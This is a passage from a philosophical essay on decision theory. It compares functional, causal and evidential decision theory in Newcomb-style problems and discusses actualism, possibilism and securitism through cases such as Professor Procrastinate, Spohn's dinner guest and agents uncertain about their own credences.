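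But Gloria cannot advise the man, because his problem is only roughly decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines her calling the problem "not applicable" unless the driver is an ideal predictor. He intended his full theory, timeless decision theory, to agree with Gloria where she has an answer and also to cover cases like this one.

Gibbard and Harper described a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent learns what is in the first box before deciding whether to take the $1,000 too. In their story, 10,000 of the million people who have taken part found $1,000,000 in the first box, and only 100 of those took the extra $1,000. The others explained that if they were the sort of person who would take it, they wouldn't be millionaires. Gibbard and Harper thought this absurd, since CDT and EDT both recommend that people take money they can see. Yudkowsky answers that anyone who could choose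 in advance how they would decide would choose to leave the $1,000 behind.

The case is harder to accept when both boxes are transparent and the predictor has made a mistake. An agent that follows FDT may see that the million is missing, yet take the empty box and give up $1,000. Matching boxes made of glass can have a similar result. If the agent always takes whichever box is full, either prediction will come true, so the predictor could put in $10 just as well as $100. If the agent always goes right, it earns $95 on average. FDT therefore appears to recommend going right even on the one occasion in twenty when the agent can see $10 on the left and nothing on the right.

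Neither Parfit's case nor the transparent version of Newcomb's problem supports the independence requirement. According to CDT, every rescued man should keep the $100 and every agent should take both transparent boxes, whatever their dispositions. According to FDT, they should all do the opposite. Both theories satisfy the requirement here, so if FDT is better in these cases, it must be for some other reason.

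### The threat made by mistake

*Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* adapts another of Parfit's stories to argue against Gauthier. Tom is disposed to carry out his threats at any cost to himself, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up both himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines his shoes. Joe shines them, then takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore all threats, and Tom leaves him alone. One day, because of a mental glitch, Tom threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat, and they both die.

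Taking the pill may well have been sensible. Suppose Tom would otherwise have threatened Joe every day for ten years, and Joe would have paid $10 to avoid each of those 3,650 threats, or $36,500 in all. If there was a one in a thousand chance of a mistaken threat during that time, the pill was worth taking as long as Joe valued his life at less than $36.5 million. But when the mistaken threat arrives, refusing to shine the shoes gets Joe killed and saves him only the equivalent of $10. On Gauthier's view, the refusal is still rational because it came from the best disposition. The post's author considers it as disastrously foolish as Tom's slip.

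One commenter on the post replied that theories like Yudkowsky's are meant only for situations where the world responds to what an agent would do and not to how it thinks. This restriction excludes another of the post's examples, a demon that tortures anyone whose reasoning is too good, but it doesn't exclude Joe's case, because Tom responds to what Joe would do on every day except the last.

A better reply is that Joe took the wrong pill. If he can tell a mistaken threat from a deliberate one, he would do better with a disposition to ignore only deliberate threats. Tom's glitches don't depend on how Joe would respond to them, so giving in to them doesn't encourage more threats. A disposition-based theory could then recommend shining the shoes. But if Joe can't tell the difference, or Tom could fake a glitch, the best disposition Joe can have may be to ignore all threats, in which case the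 theory would still recommend that he let himself be blown up.

### Faring better overall

Defenders of FDT mostly answer such cases by appealing to its overall performance. Yudkowsky and Soares compare theories by how much utility their followers would get on average if they faced a problem repeatedly. In *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, Topper (2020) has the theories compete in a simulated evolutionary setting and reports that FDT also performs well in more classical problems of game theory. Topper takes the pragmatic view that, because all the theories aim to maximise expected utility, we should use whichever does so most effectively.

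An evolutionary contest can show which dispositions spread in a given environment. With the figures above, it would favour people who take Joe's pill. But it would favour them just as much if ignoring the mistaken threat were irrational, so it can't settle whether a good disposition can lead to an irrational act.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz questions the score. He considers a blackmailer who will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely good, but not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain you will never be in such a situation again. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz thinks this is insane, since you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He admits that neither side can prove its verdict from premises the other accepts.

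Among people who face this blackmailer, those who follow CDT do far better than those who follow FDT. FDT comes out ahead only if we also count how often each group gets blackmailed. Schwarz grants that this is reasonable to count. An engineer would want to know it before building an agent to do well over its lifetime. But which agent the engineer should build depends on the agent's environment. If someone were set on giving worse options to agents that follow FDT, the engineer should build some other kind.

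The engineer could also leave the decision theory alone and change what the agent wants. In Schwarz's version of the twins' dilemma, each twin gets one year in prison if both stay silent and five if both confess. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other gets ten. A twin who cares about both sentences equally wants the lowest total. If her twin stays silent, the total is two years if she stays silent too and ten if she confesses. If her twin confesses, the total is ten either way. She can therefore follow CDT and stay silent. Schwarz would build agents like this for a world like ours.

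The same trick works in matching boxes. An agent that expects to find the money on the left values going left at $9.50 and going right at $5. If it also valued going right for its own sake at $5, it would go right under CDT. But adding that preference changes the payoffs, and therefore the problem, so it doesn't show that going right was the solution for an agent that cared only about money.

### Wishing one could be bound

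Causal theorists can also blame the agent's inability to commit itself. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) examines the *Binding Principle*, which he finds in work by Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne. According to this principle, a counterintuitive result does not count against a decision theory if it arises only for agents who cannot bind themselves to a future course of action.

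Their example is Satan's Apple. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one at a time, faster and faster, finishing within two minutes. The whole apple is worth 1 to her. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she will be expelled from Eden, which is worth −10. Taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, whatever she does about the others. So she takes them all and ends up with −9, although she could have had 0 by refusing every piece. If she could bind herself to stop after some finite number of pieces, CDT and EDT would both permit it.

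To bind herself, the agent needs an extra option, such as a device that makes the later choices for her. Willpower alone would not be enough because, as Meacham points out, an agent who always follows standard decision theory can't carry out a plan that violates it.

Meacham rejects the principle. He thinks it fails for reasons similar to those that defeat an earlier defence of decision theories, which appealed to mixed acts, in which the agent leaves its choice to chance. A traveller in Death in Damascus who could toss a coin that Death can't foresee would be better off, but a traveller without such a coin still needs advice. Meacham also reports Elga's point that the principle needs a restriction, because without one it would excuse a rule requiring people to maximise expected utility if they could bind themselves and to minimise it if they could not.

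Matching boxes gives a further reason to doubt the Binding Principle. Before the prediction, a CDT agent that can bind itself will commit to going right, because this causes the predictor to put $100 there. CDT leads an agent to the left box only if the agent can't bind itself, so the principle would excuse CDT completely. But dispositions matter only for these agents, since a binding commitment would override any disposition. If we accepted the principle, we could no longer count this kind of self-justifying mistake against a theory.

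An agent that can't commit to a choice in advance may even prefer to stay ignorant. Yudkowsky describes a Newcomb problem in which there is a 10% chance that the predictor waits and fills the opaque box after seeing the agent's choice. An agent that follows CDT and doesn't know which kind of round it is in takes one box, because a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 payment is worth more than $1,000. If the predictor is always right, the agent gets the million. Suppose a friend offers, before any prediction, to reveal which kind of round it will be. In nine cases out of ten, the agent would learn that the prediction comes first, take both boxes, and get $1,000. Its expected winnings would fall to $100,900, so it should be willing to pay up to $899,100 to avoid being told.

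### Supposing the impossible

FDT has a technical difficulty that bears on self-knowledge. If an agent's function outputs "right" for matching boxes, that is a mathematical fact, and the agent must suppose it false to evaluate going left. Schwarz objects that we have no good theory of how to do this. When mathematicians suppose something false to refute it, they accept whatever follows, and everything follows from a contradiction. By that standard, if the function had output "left", the left box would have held $10, and also a million dollars or a round square. The agent that took the $5 because of a spurious proof had this kind of problem.

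Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would no longer be coherent under such a supposition, because the agent would still be certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that contradicts that arithmetic. It is also unclear whether the function's outputs for other problems should stay the same. If they change too, an agent might choose an act in one problem because of the advantages of a different act in another.

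Yudkowsky accepts that an agent using his theory imagines impossible worlds, one for every option it doesn't take. He thinks this is harmless as long as the agent doesn't yet know which of them are impossible. Even if an agent can guess what it will do, it doesn't know this as a logical fact if it admits any chance that further thought will change its answer. But an agent that had proved it would go left would know that the worlds where it doesn't are impossible, so this defence would not apply to it. EDT also fails for an agent that is certain of what it will do, so FDT has not clearly escaped the problem.

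Schwarz suggests a simpler supposition, "I am the kind of agent who chooses this option in this problem". This is always possible, since there could be agents of either kind. In matching boxes, it gives the familiar values of $95 and $9.50. It explicitly replaces the agent's actual disposition with a supposed one, so an agent could use it even if it were certain it was disposed to go left. It would also bring FDT much closer to Gauthier's view.

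### One predictor and two procedures

FDT keeps an agent's disposition out of its calculation only if the predictor responds to the function the agent is using to decide. Suppose the predictor instead looks at a habit that someone else trained into the agent, and the agent can override this habit by thinking. Like the chewing-gum gene, the habit would have been the same whatever the function's output, so FDT treats the prediction as fixed. It therefore recommends right to an agent with a habit of going right but left to an agent with a habit of going left, which makes going left a self-justifying mistake again.

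A defender of FDT could point out that most habits come from an agent's own past decisions. If the same function produced those decisions, supposing that it outputs "right" also changes the habit that the predictor saw. This is a good answer for habits the agent formed by choosing, but not for those it acquired in other ways. Fisher's theory does better here if the training happened at or after the critical point and before the prediction, because it compares the two habits the agent could have acquired and recommends right to everyone. As a result, an agent with the bad habit now expects $5 when it could have expected $9.50.

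The solution can also vary with the agent's procedure. Suppose one agent runs a program that always outputs "left" and another runs a program that always outputs "right". A predictor simulates only the first program and fills both agents' boxes according to the result, so each agent has $10 on the left and nothing on the right. FDT implies that each agent should do the opposite of what it is disposed to do. The first should go right, because if its program had output "right", the simulation would have done so too, and there would have been $100 on the right. The second should take the $10 on the left, because the simulation doesn't depend on the second program's output.

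Schwarz's Procreation case is similar. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would much rather be miserable than not exist. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If the son also follows FDT, he must suppose that a recommendation against having children would have applied to his father too, in which case he himself would probably never have been born. So he has children and is miserable. A son who follows CDT and has the same kind of father can remain childless without supposing that his father would have done the same.

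A defender can say that these agents face different problems, because the first agent's output is tied to the prediction and the second agent's is not. That difference is real, like the difference in genotype that made different vaccines right for different people. But both agents face the same boxes with the same contents, and either would get the same money for the same act. We can count their problems as different only if we already accept that subjunctive dependence matters.

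### A problem built against any theory

Comparing theories by their overall success requires a class of fair problems, since otherwise someone could make any theory look bad. In Yudkowsky's Alphabetical Box, a superintelligence will kill an agent's daughter unless the agent chooses between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Agents that choose alphabetically do better here, but this doesn't show that choosing alphabetically is rational. Yudkowsky and Soares call a problem unfair if it rewards or punishes agents directly for their decision procedures, but not if it rewards or punishes them for how they are predicted to act.

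Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, describes a problem that seems to pass this test but still defeats any given decision theory, here called XDT. An agent can take either a transparent box containing $1,000 or an opaque box, but not both. The opaque box is empty if XDT permits taking it and otherwise contains $2,000. The agent knows all this.

| What XDT permits | Opaque box contains | Agent following XDT gets | Another agent could get |
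|---|---|---|---|
| Only the transparent box | $2,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Only the opaque box | $0 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Either box | $0 | $1,000 or $0 | $1,000 |

In the first two rows, a theory that recommends the opposite of XDT earns $1,000 more. In the third row, a theory that always recommends the transparent box never does worse than XDT and may do better. To fill the boxes, someone only has to work out what XDT permits, not predict the agent or know which theory it follows. The boxes therefore have the same contents for everyone.

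Even Gloria fails here, although she is supposed to do at least as well as anyone in every decision-determined problem. Let XDT be her own rule. If she takes the transparent box, the opaque one holds $2,000 and she should have taken it instead. If her rule permits the opaque box, it is empty and she should take the transparent one. No agent can both know the true table of results and always choose the best row.

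XDT might still be right to recommend the transparent box, since its followers get $1,000 if it does and nothing if it permits only the opaque box. If XDT were FDT, FDT would give its own followers this advice. But when XDT recommends the transparent box, the opaque box contains $2,000, and an agent that follows some other theory would surely be right to take that box. Skalse notes that the rational act would then depend, in a peculiar way, on which theory the agent follows, and suspects that this amounts to saying that the agents face different problems.

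Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two agents' situations can be equivalent. They are *physically* equivalent if the same acts have the same consequences, *experientially* equivalent if the agents observe the same things before choosing, and *epistemically* equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to everything. Followers of XDT and its rival are in physically and experientially equivalent situations. But if they know which theory they follow, they assign different probabilities to their own acts, so their situations are not epistemically equivalent. We could dismiss the counterexample by comparing theories only in epistemically equivalent situations, but Skalse observes that this would also rule out comparing CDT with EDT in Newcomb's problem whenever the agents can predict their own choices.

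It would also make the independence requirement empty. CDT always gives the same advice to two agents with the same values and the same probabilities, since it uses nothing else. The agents who go left and right in matching boxes differ in what they expect the boxes to contain. If that were enough to give them different problems, CDT could never violate the requirement.

We could instead forbid problems in which the payoffs depend on what the theory under examination recommends, but this could rule out Newcomb's problem, where FDT is supposed to do well. The predictor might work by learning that an agent follows FDT and calculating what FDT recommends. The ban would also make fairness relative to a theory, so we could no longer use one set of problems to compare all theories.

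A more promising test is whether the rules of the problem single out a particular theory or procedure. In matching boxes, the predictor puts money wherever it expects the agent to go, whoever the agent is. Skalse's rules, by contrast, mention XDT by name. If the opaque box were empty whenever the *agent's own* theory permitted taking it, no agent following its theory could get more than $1,000, and every theory should recommend the transparent box. This test keeps Newcomb's problem and matching boxes and excludes the predictor that simulates only one program. Applying it doesn't require assuming that any theory is correct.

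Whether a problem passes depends on how we describe it, though. The twins' dilemma passes if we say that the other prisoner reasons like whoever is choosing, but fails if we say that the other prisoner runs a certain program, which happens to be the agent's own. Both descriptions can be true of the same two prisoners, and the agent has to make a choice even when they are.

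## When may an agent count its own failings among the facts?

Someone who knows that he can't stop at one drink has a good reason not to go to the pub. The independence requirement would be a bad one if it meant he had to ignore this about himself. It has to let agents use some of what they know about their own weaknesses, but it must not count a bad choice as right because the agent is disposed to make it.

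Most of the relevant work is in ethics and concerns Professor Procrastinate, a character Holly Smith introduced in 1978. In Jackson and Pargetter's version (*Oughts, options, and actualism*, 1986), the professor is invited to review a book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. But if he accepts, he will keep putting it off and nobody will review the book, which is the worst outcome. Nothing prevents him from writing the review, and Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, calls his procrastination a vice rather than a compulsion.

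Suppose that accepting and writing the review is worth 10, accepting and failing to write it is worth −20, and declining is worth 0. If Procrastinate has a 20% chance of writing the review once he accepts, accepting is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × (−20) = −14, so he should decline. A diligent colleague with a 95% chance should accept, because accepting is worth 8.5 for her. Accepting is better than declining only when the chance of writing the review is above two-thirds.

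The two professors should do different things because their dispositions differ, which seems quite reasonable. But these dispositions concern a later choice, between writing and delaying. A habit of accepting or declining invitations would not change the figures. The independence requirement is therefore consistent with this case if it covers only dispositions towards the options the agent is now choosing between.

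Now suppose Procrastinate accepts anyway. When the time comes, he can write, which is worth 10, or delay, which is worth −20. Writing is better by 30, however likely he is to delay. So his disposition to delay doesn't justify delaying, even though it made declining right.

### What he would do and what he could do

Actualists hold that Procrastinate ought to decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted. Possibilists hold that he ought to accept, because accepting is part of the best course of action he could carry out. The two sides can agree about what he is able to do and still disagree about whether his own future free choices belong among the facts of his situation. The debate usually assumes a definite fact about what he would do, whereas the illustration gives only a 20% chance. *Probabilism* proposes a view for people who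 think free agents have an open future.

The main objection to possibilism is that it can recommend acts that would lead to disaster. In *Actualism, Possibilism, and the Nature of Consequentialism*, Cohen and Timmerman describe a case in which Alice's former partner invites her to a wedding. If she goes, she will get drunk, drive home and kill three pedestrians. She could go and stay sober, which would be best, so possibilism implies that she ought to go.

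Possibilists answer that Alice has more than one obligation. Unconditionally, she ought to go and stay sober. Given that she won't stay sober, she ought to stay at home. This makes possibilism easier to accept, but the advice she needs then comes from the conditional obligation. If Procrastinate asked a friend what to do, the friend should surely tell him to decline. The philosopher Fred Feldman agrees, but thinks this advice would be useful though false. He compares the case to that of a child who always does the opposite of what we say. If lives depend on the child turning right, we should tell the child to turn left, although the child ought to turn right.

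Possibilism looks especially odd when only the agent's own interests are at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) reports Christopher Woodard's example of someone afraid of flying who considers buying a plane ticket. She could board the plane, but she wouldn't, so it seems foolish to buy the ticket. Baker points out that people who overeat shouldn't keep junk food in the house, even if they are free to leave it in the cupboard.

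Actualism has the opposite fault of excusing people because of their own vices. Baker describes Sarah, who can prevent an explosion at a power plant by holding down a lever. A spider is on the lever, and Sarah is afraid of spiders, but she is still free to hold on. If she tries, she will give up and run, and all her colleagues will die. If she sounds the alarm and leaves at once, half of them will survive. Under actualism, she should sound the alarm. But she can hardly justify letting half her colleagues die by saying that she would otherwise have chosen to let them all die.

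The Stanford Encyclopedia gives a starker case. If a murderer kills one person today, he will kill nobody tomorrow. Otherwise, he will kill ten people tomorrow. Actualism implies that he ought to kill someone today, although he could easily refrain from killing on both days. An actualist can reply that the one murder prevents ten. That would give a bystander a good reason to let him kill one person if nobody else could stop him altogether, but the murderer can choose to kill nobody.

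Possibilism can also be too lenient. In another of the Encyclopedia's examples, Apathetic Andy can either play video games or read the philosopher Peter Singer tonight, and he can give the same amount to charity tomorrow either way. Both plans would be equally good if he carried them out, but he will give only if he reads Singer first. Possibilism still permits him to play video games, because doing so is part of one of the best plans open to him, even though reading Singer is the one thing that would overcome his selfishness.

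Jackson and Pargetter try to accommodate both reactions to Procrastinate. Chung (2019), in *On the Dynamics of Professor Procrastinate*, states these as the judgements that Professor Procrastinate ought to accept and write, and that he ought not to accept. According to Jackson and Pargetter, the judgements concern different sets of options. He ought to decline if the options are accepting and declining, but he ought to accept and write if the options are whole courses of action.

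Procrastinate can't both decline and write the review, but in a passage quoted in *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), Jackson and Pargetter argue that he can still do everything he ought to do. If he accepted and wrote the review, it would no longer be true that he would fail to write it, so he would never have had an obligation to decline. This gives up the natural principle that someone who ought to do two things together ought to do each of them. It also leaves Procrastinate with two instructions when the editor calls, and he needs to know which to follow.

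### What he can ensure now

*Securitism*, a position between actualism and possibilism, holds that an agent should begin the best course of action it can secure by what it does or intends now. If Procrastinate would fail to write the review no matter what he resolved today, he can't secure it, so he should decline. But suppose he would fail only because he would decide to break his promise as soon as he accepted, and that he would write the review if he decided to write it instead. Then he ought to accept and write, because the only obstacle is a decision he is free not to make.

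This clearly separates the present failing from the future one when little time passes between them. Sarah runs moments after she grabs the lever. If deciding now to hold on would keep her there, her fear is no excuse for leaving. If it wouldn't, her flight counts among the facts under securitism, much as a colleague's would.

With probabilities, the test becomes how far the agent's present decision controls the later act. If a firm resolution raised Procrastinate's chance of writing from 20% to 70%, accepting with that resolution would be worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1, slightly more than declining. He should then accept, even though he still couldn't ensure that he would write. In matching boxes, an agent's decision to go right is excellent evidence that it will go right, but Procrastinate's decision to write is weaker evidence because he has decided to write reviews before and not written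 them.

Securitism still excuses people whose vices are strong enough to defeat their resolutions. Cohen and Timmerman also discuss a problem they attribute to Jacob Ross, which concerns advice about the future. In another version of Alice's story, staying sober at the wedding is worth 20, getting drunk there is worth −20, working on a paper at home is worth 15, and playing video games at home is worth 5. Whatever she resolves today, she would get drunk if she went to the wedding and play video games if she declined and went home. The best she can secure today is therefore playing video games, so securitism implies that she ought to decline and then play them. But once she is at home, she will be able to work on the paper, and securitism will imply that she ought to do that instead.

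Ross calls such advice *nonratifiable*, because the theory will reverse it before the agent can act on it. (Jeffrey's test, by contrast, is whether an agent would prefer another option after deciding on this one.) Alice's case shows that securitism doesn't fully account for the difference between declining and delaying. When she compares the wedding with an evening at home, her laziness is a good reason to *expect* that she would play video games, but the theory turns this expectation into an obligation. Ross proposed a version of securitism to avoid the problem, though Cohen and Timmerman argue that it fails too. A securitist could instead use later failings to choose the next step, but prescribe later acts only when their time comes.

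### Two senses of "ought"

*Hybrid* views keep both verdicts on Procrastinate by giving "ought" two senses. Cohen and Timmerman favour this approach, and *Moral Obligations* defends two versions of it. In *Effective altruism's underspecification problem*, Timmerman (2019) prefers a view that is possibilist about what makes an act right and actualist about how to decide. By the possibilist standard, Procrastinate ought to accept and write, and he does wrong if he declines, but by the actualist standard he should still decide to decline. Timmerman calls this second sense the practical "ought", and in this sense someone can be required to do something wrong now to prevent themselves from doing something worse later.

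This explains why we criticise Procrastinate even if we are glad he declined. It also fits Baker's example of Bob, a tennis player who has just lost and will attack his opponent if he goes to shake hands. Bob should walk away, but his opponent may still resent the rudeness, since Bob was free to shake hands peacefully. The drawback is that "what ought I to do?" no longer has a single answer. A defender can reply that the agent should follow the practical "ought" and that we use the moral one to judge how well it did. But then the practical "ought" is the one that corresponds to a decision theory's solution, and it counts the agent's future failings among the facts, just as actualism does.

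Michael McKinsey goes further and allows many levels of obligation. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates his view with Ben, who can press nothing and kill nobody, or press one of three buttons. The first kills one person, the second kills two, and the third kills three. If Ben presses the third, he violates a primary obligation to press nothing, a secondary obligation to press the first, and a third-level obligation to press the second. If he had pressed nothing, he would have had no lesser obligations to violate. On this view, an agent's failings can give it further obligations, but they never cancel its obligation to do the best thing it can.

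### Ulysses and the dinner guest

Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens, whose song lured sailors to their deaths, so he ordered his crew to tie him to the mast. He counted his future weakness among the facts, but he didn't conclude that giving in to it would be right. In *Strategic Rationality*, Spohn turns this kind of foresight into a general rule.

Agents usually plan for different ways the outside world might turn out. Spohn thinks they should also plan for the beliefs and desires they will have when they make later choices. He calls these, together with the options available, the agent's future *decision situations*. Learning something puts the agent in a superior situation, while forgetting something or getting drunk puts it in an inferior one. A change of taste may do neither. Roughly, an agent should seek superior situations and guard against inferior ones.

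Spohn's rule separates predicting a later choice from evaluating it. The agent predicts the choice using the beliefs and desires it will have then, because a plan is no good if the agent would abandon it when the time came. It evaluates the choice from the situation it would have been in if it had undergone only changes for the better. If the only change is that it gets drunk, it evaluates the choice using its present sober judgement.

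His example is a guest on his way to a dinner party in the country, where he will drink a lot of wine. He can drive there or take a cab. If he takes a cab, he will have to take one home as well. If he drives, he can choose at the end of the evening. Spohn's figures are:

| Plan | Value as he will judge it when drunk | Value as he judges it when sober |
|---|---|---|
| Cab there and back | −40 | −40 |
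| Drive there, cab home | −30 | −30 |
| Drive there and back | −5 | −50 |

By his sober judgement, the best plan is to drive there and take a cab home, and a possibilist would recommend it. But after drinking he will prefer to drive, so he would end up driving home drunk. His choice is therefore between taking cabs, which he values at −40, and driving both ways, which he values at −50, so he should take a cab from the start. If he had trusted his drunken evaluation, he would have valued driving both ways at −5 and taken the car.

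A disposition to drive drunk thus makes it right to take the cab, but never to drive drunk. Spohn's rule also fits his view that agents have no credences about the options they are choosing between, since agents who follow it predict only their later choices.

The rule works because the guest can recognise in advance that wine will impair his judgement. Spohn takes the ranking of situations as given and says it expresses the agent's own assessment, so a guest who thought wine made him wise would rank the drunken situation higher and drive. The rule also has nothing to correct if there is no change. An agent that has always gone left in matching boxes, and still would, has no earlier and better judgement to rely on.

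### When the failing lies in the present choice

Holly Smith devised another case to show what goes wrong when agents treat their present acts as given. Jones is driving through a tunnel behind a slow truck. It would be best to stay in her lane and not accelerate. But she is about to change lanes without accelerating, which is illegal and will disrupt the traffic. Changing lanes while accelerating would disrupt it less, but if she accelerated without changing lanes, she would hit the truck.

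Since Jones is going to change lanes, it seems that she should accelerate. Since she isn't going to accelerate, it seems that she should stay in her lane. If she follows both pieces of advice, she accelerates in her own lane and hits the truck. Each piece of advice takes one of Jones's own free choices as given. Smith concludes that we should compare complete combinations of the acts an agent could perform now, without assuming that she will perform any particular one.

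Cohen and Timmerman observe that everyone in the debate accepts a similar limit. What Alice would freely do next, in her present circumstances, has no bearing on what she ought to do next. Even actualists agree that once she is at the wedding, she ought to stay sober, although she is going to drink. She can make that prediction false by not drinking.

An agent in matching boxes that reasons "I am going to go left, so I should go left" breaks this rule. But an agent that follows CDT infers from its disposition where the money is, then chooses accordingly. Its choice can make the prediction about its act false, but not its conclusion about the boxes.

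A small change to Procrastinate's case makes this reasoning look more respectable. Suppose that he has accepted, but the editor knows his reputation and may have quietly found another reviewer. If so, writing the review wastes a week and is worth −2, while not writing is worth 0. If not, the values are 10 and −20 as before. Let r be the probability that there is another reviewer. Then

value of writing = 10(1 − r) − 2r = 10 − 12r

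value of not writing = −20(1 − r) = −20 + 20r.

Writing is better unless r exceeds 30/32, or about 94%, so a professor with an ordinary reputation should write. But if he is so notorious that he can be 95% sure of a replacement, writing is worth −1.4 and not writing is worth −1, so his disposition to delay does make it right to delay.

If the editor telephoned Procrastinate to say that someone else had written the review, nobody would think he should still write it. If he got no such call and said, "I never write these things, so they can't be counting on me," it would sound much more like an excuse. Yet he may be right, and his reputation is good evidence that they aren't counting on him. He has a duty to find out if he can, but an agent in matching boxes has no one to ask.

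Perhaps the agent should ask whether its evidence would still be good if it chose differently. Procrastinate's reputation would be just as bad if he wrote the review today. The agent's evidence would also still be good in the version of matching boxes where the predictor examines only a known disposition. In both cases the agent is responding to an effect of its past character. But if the predictor can foresee the act itself, the agent's reason for going left depends on its going left, and is no better than one Jones might give for accelerating.

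This test separates legitimate self-prediction from self-justification fairly well, but it conflicts with the independence requirement. The test allows a known disposition to justify going left, while the requirement forbids this because the disposition concerns the choice the agent is making. Someone who wants to keep the requirement must explain why going left is a mistake for that agent, or accept that the requirement doesn't apply when the agent's disposition has already affected the world.

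### Being wrong about oneself

Procrastinate knows his own weaknesses, but many people don't. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* concerns agents who can be wrong or uncertain about their own credences, utilities and available acts. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, from whom the paper takes the term, calls a condition "luminous" if an agent can know that it obtains whenever it does. The paper denies that our states of mind are luminous. For example, nobody can tell by introspection whether their credence is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358.

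Its main example is Jane, who has a credence of 1/2 that it will rain but is unsure what her credence is. She thinks there is a probability of 1/2 that it is 1/2. Someone offers her a bet that pays her $2 if her credence in rain is *not* 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. Given her probabilities, the bet's expected value is 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50, so she should take it according to standard decision theories. But she is certain to lose, because her credence is in fact 1/2. She might also lose an ordinary bet on the weather, but she could win that bet with exactly the same state of mind.

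On a *self-confident* theory, Jane should refuse the bet. Such a theory calculates expected utility by conditioning the agent's credences on the facts about her actual credences, utilities and available acts, even if she doesn't know those facts. Jane's actual credence in rain is 1/2, so the bet is worth −$1. The theory can be harder to follow, because Jane may be unable to tell what it recommends. The paper replies that agents who don't know their own credences can't reliably follow standard theories either.

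Jane's uncertainty about herself therefore doesn't affect whether she should take the bet. A self-confident theory is less helpful to an agent that underestimates itself, because the agent may not be able to tell which act the theory recommends. Suppose that Procrastinate could make himself write the review by resolving to, but gives himself only a 20% chance of succeeding. On standard theories, accepting with that resolution has a value of −14. On a self-confident theory, its value is 10 if this power counts as one of his available acts, because the theory treats the resolution as certain to work. A professor with the same doubts but no such power should still decline, and neither professor can tell whether he has the power.

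Self-confidence can make things worse in matching boxes. Suppose the predictor examines only the agent's disposition, and the agent is disposed to go left but has no idea of this. CDT and EDT both recommend going right. *Decision Theory Without Luminosity* formally includes only credences, utilities and available acts in an agent's situation, but it also says that a self-confident theory would bet with full confidence on the agent's actual "decision function". If that function includes the disposition to go left, self-confident versions of CDT and EDT will treat the disposition as known, even though the agent is unaware of it, and will therefore recommend going left.
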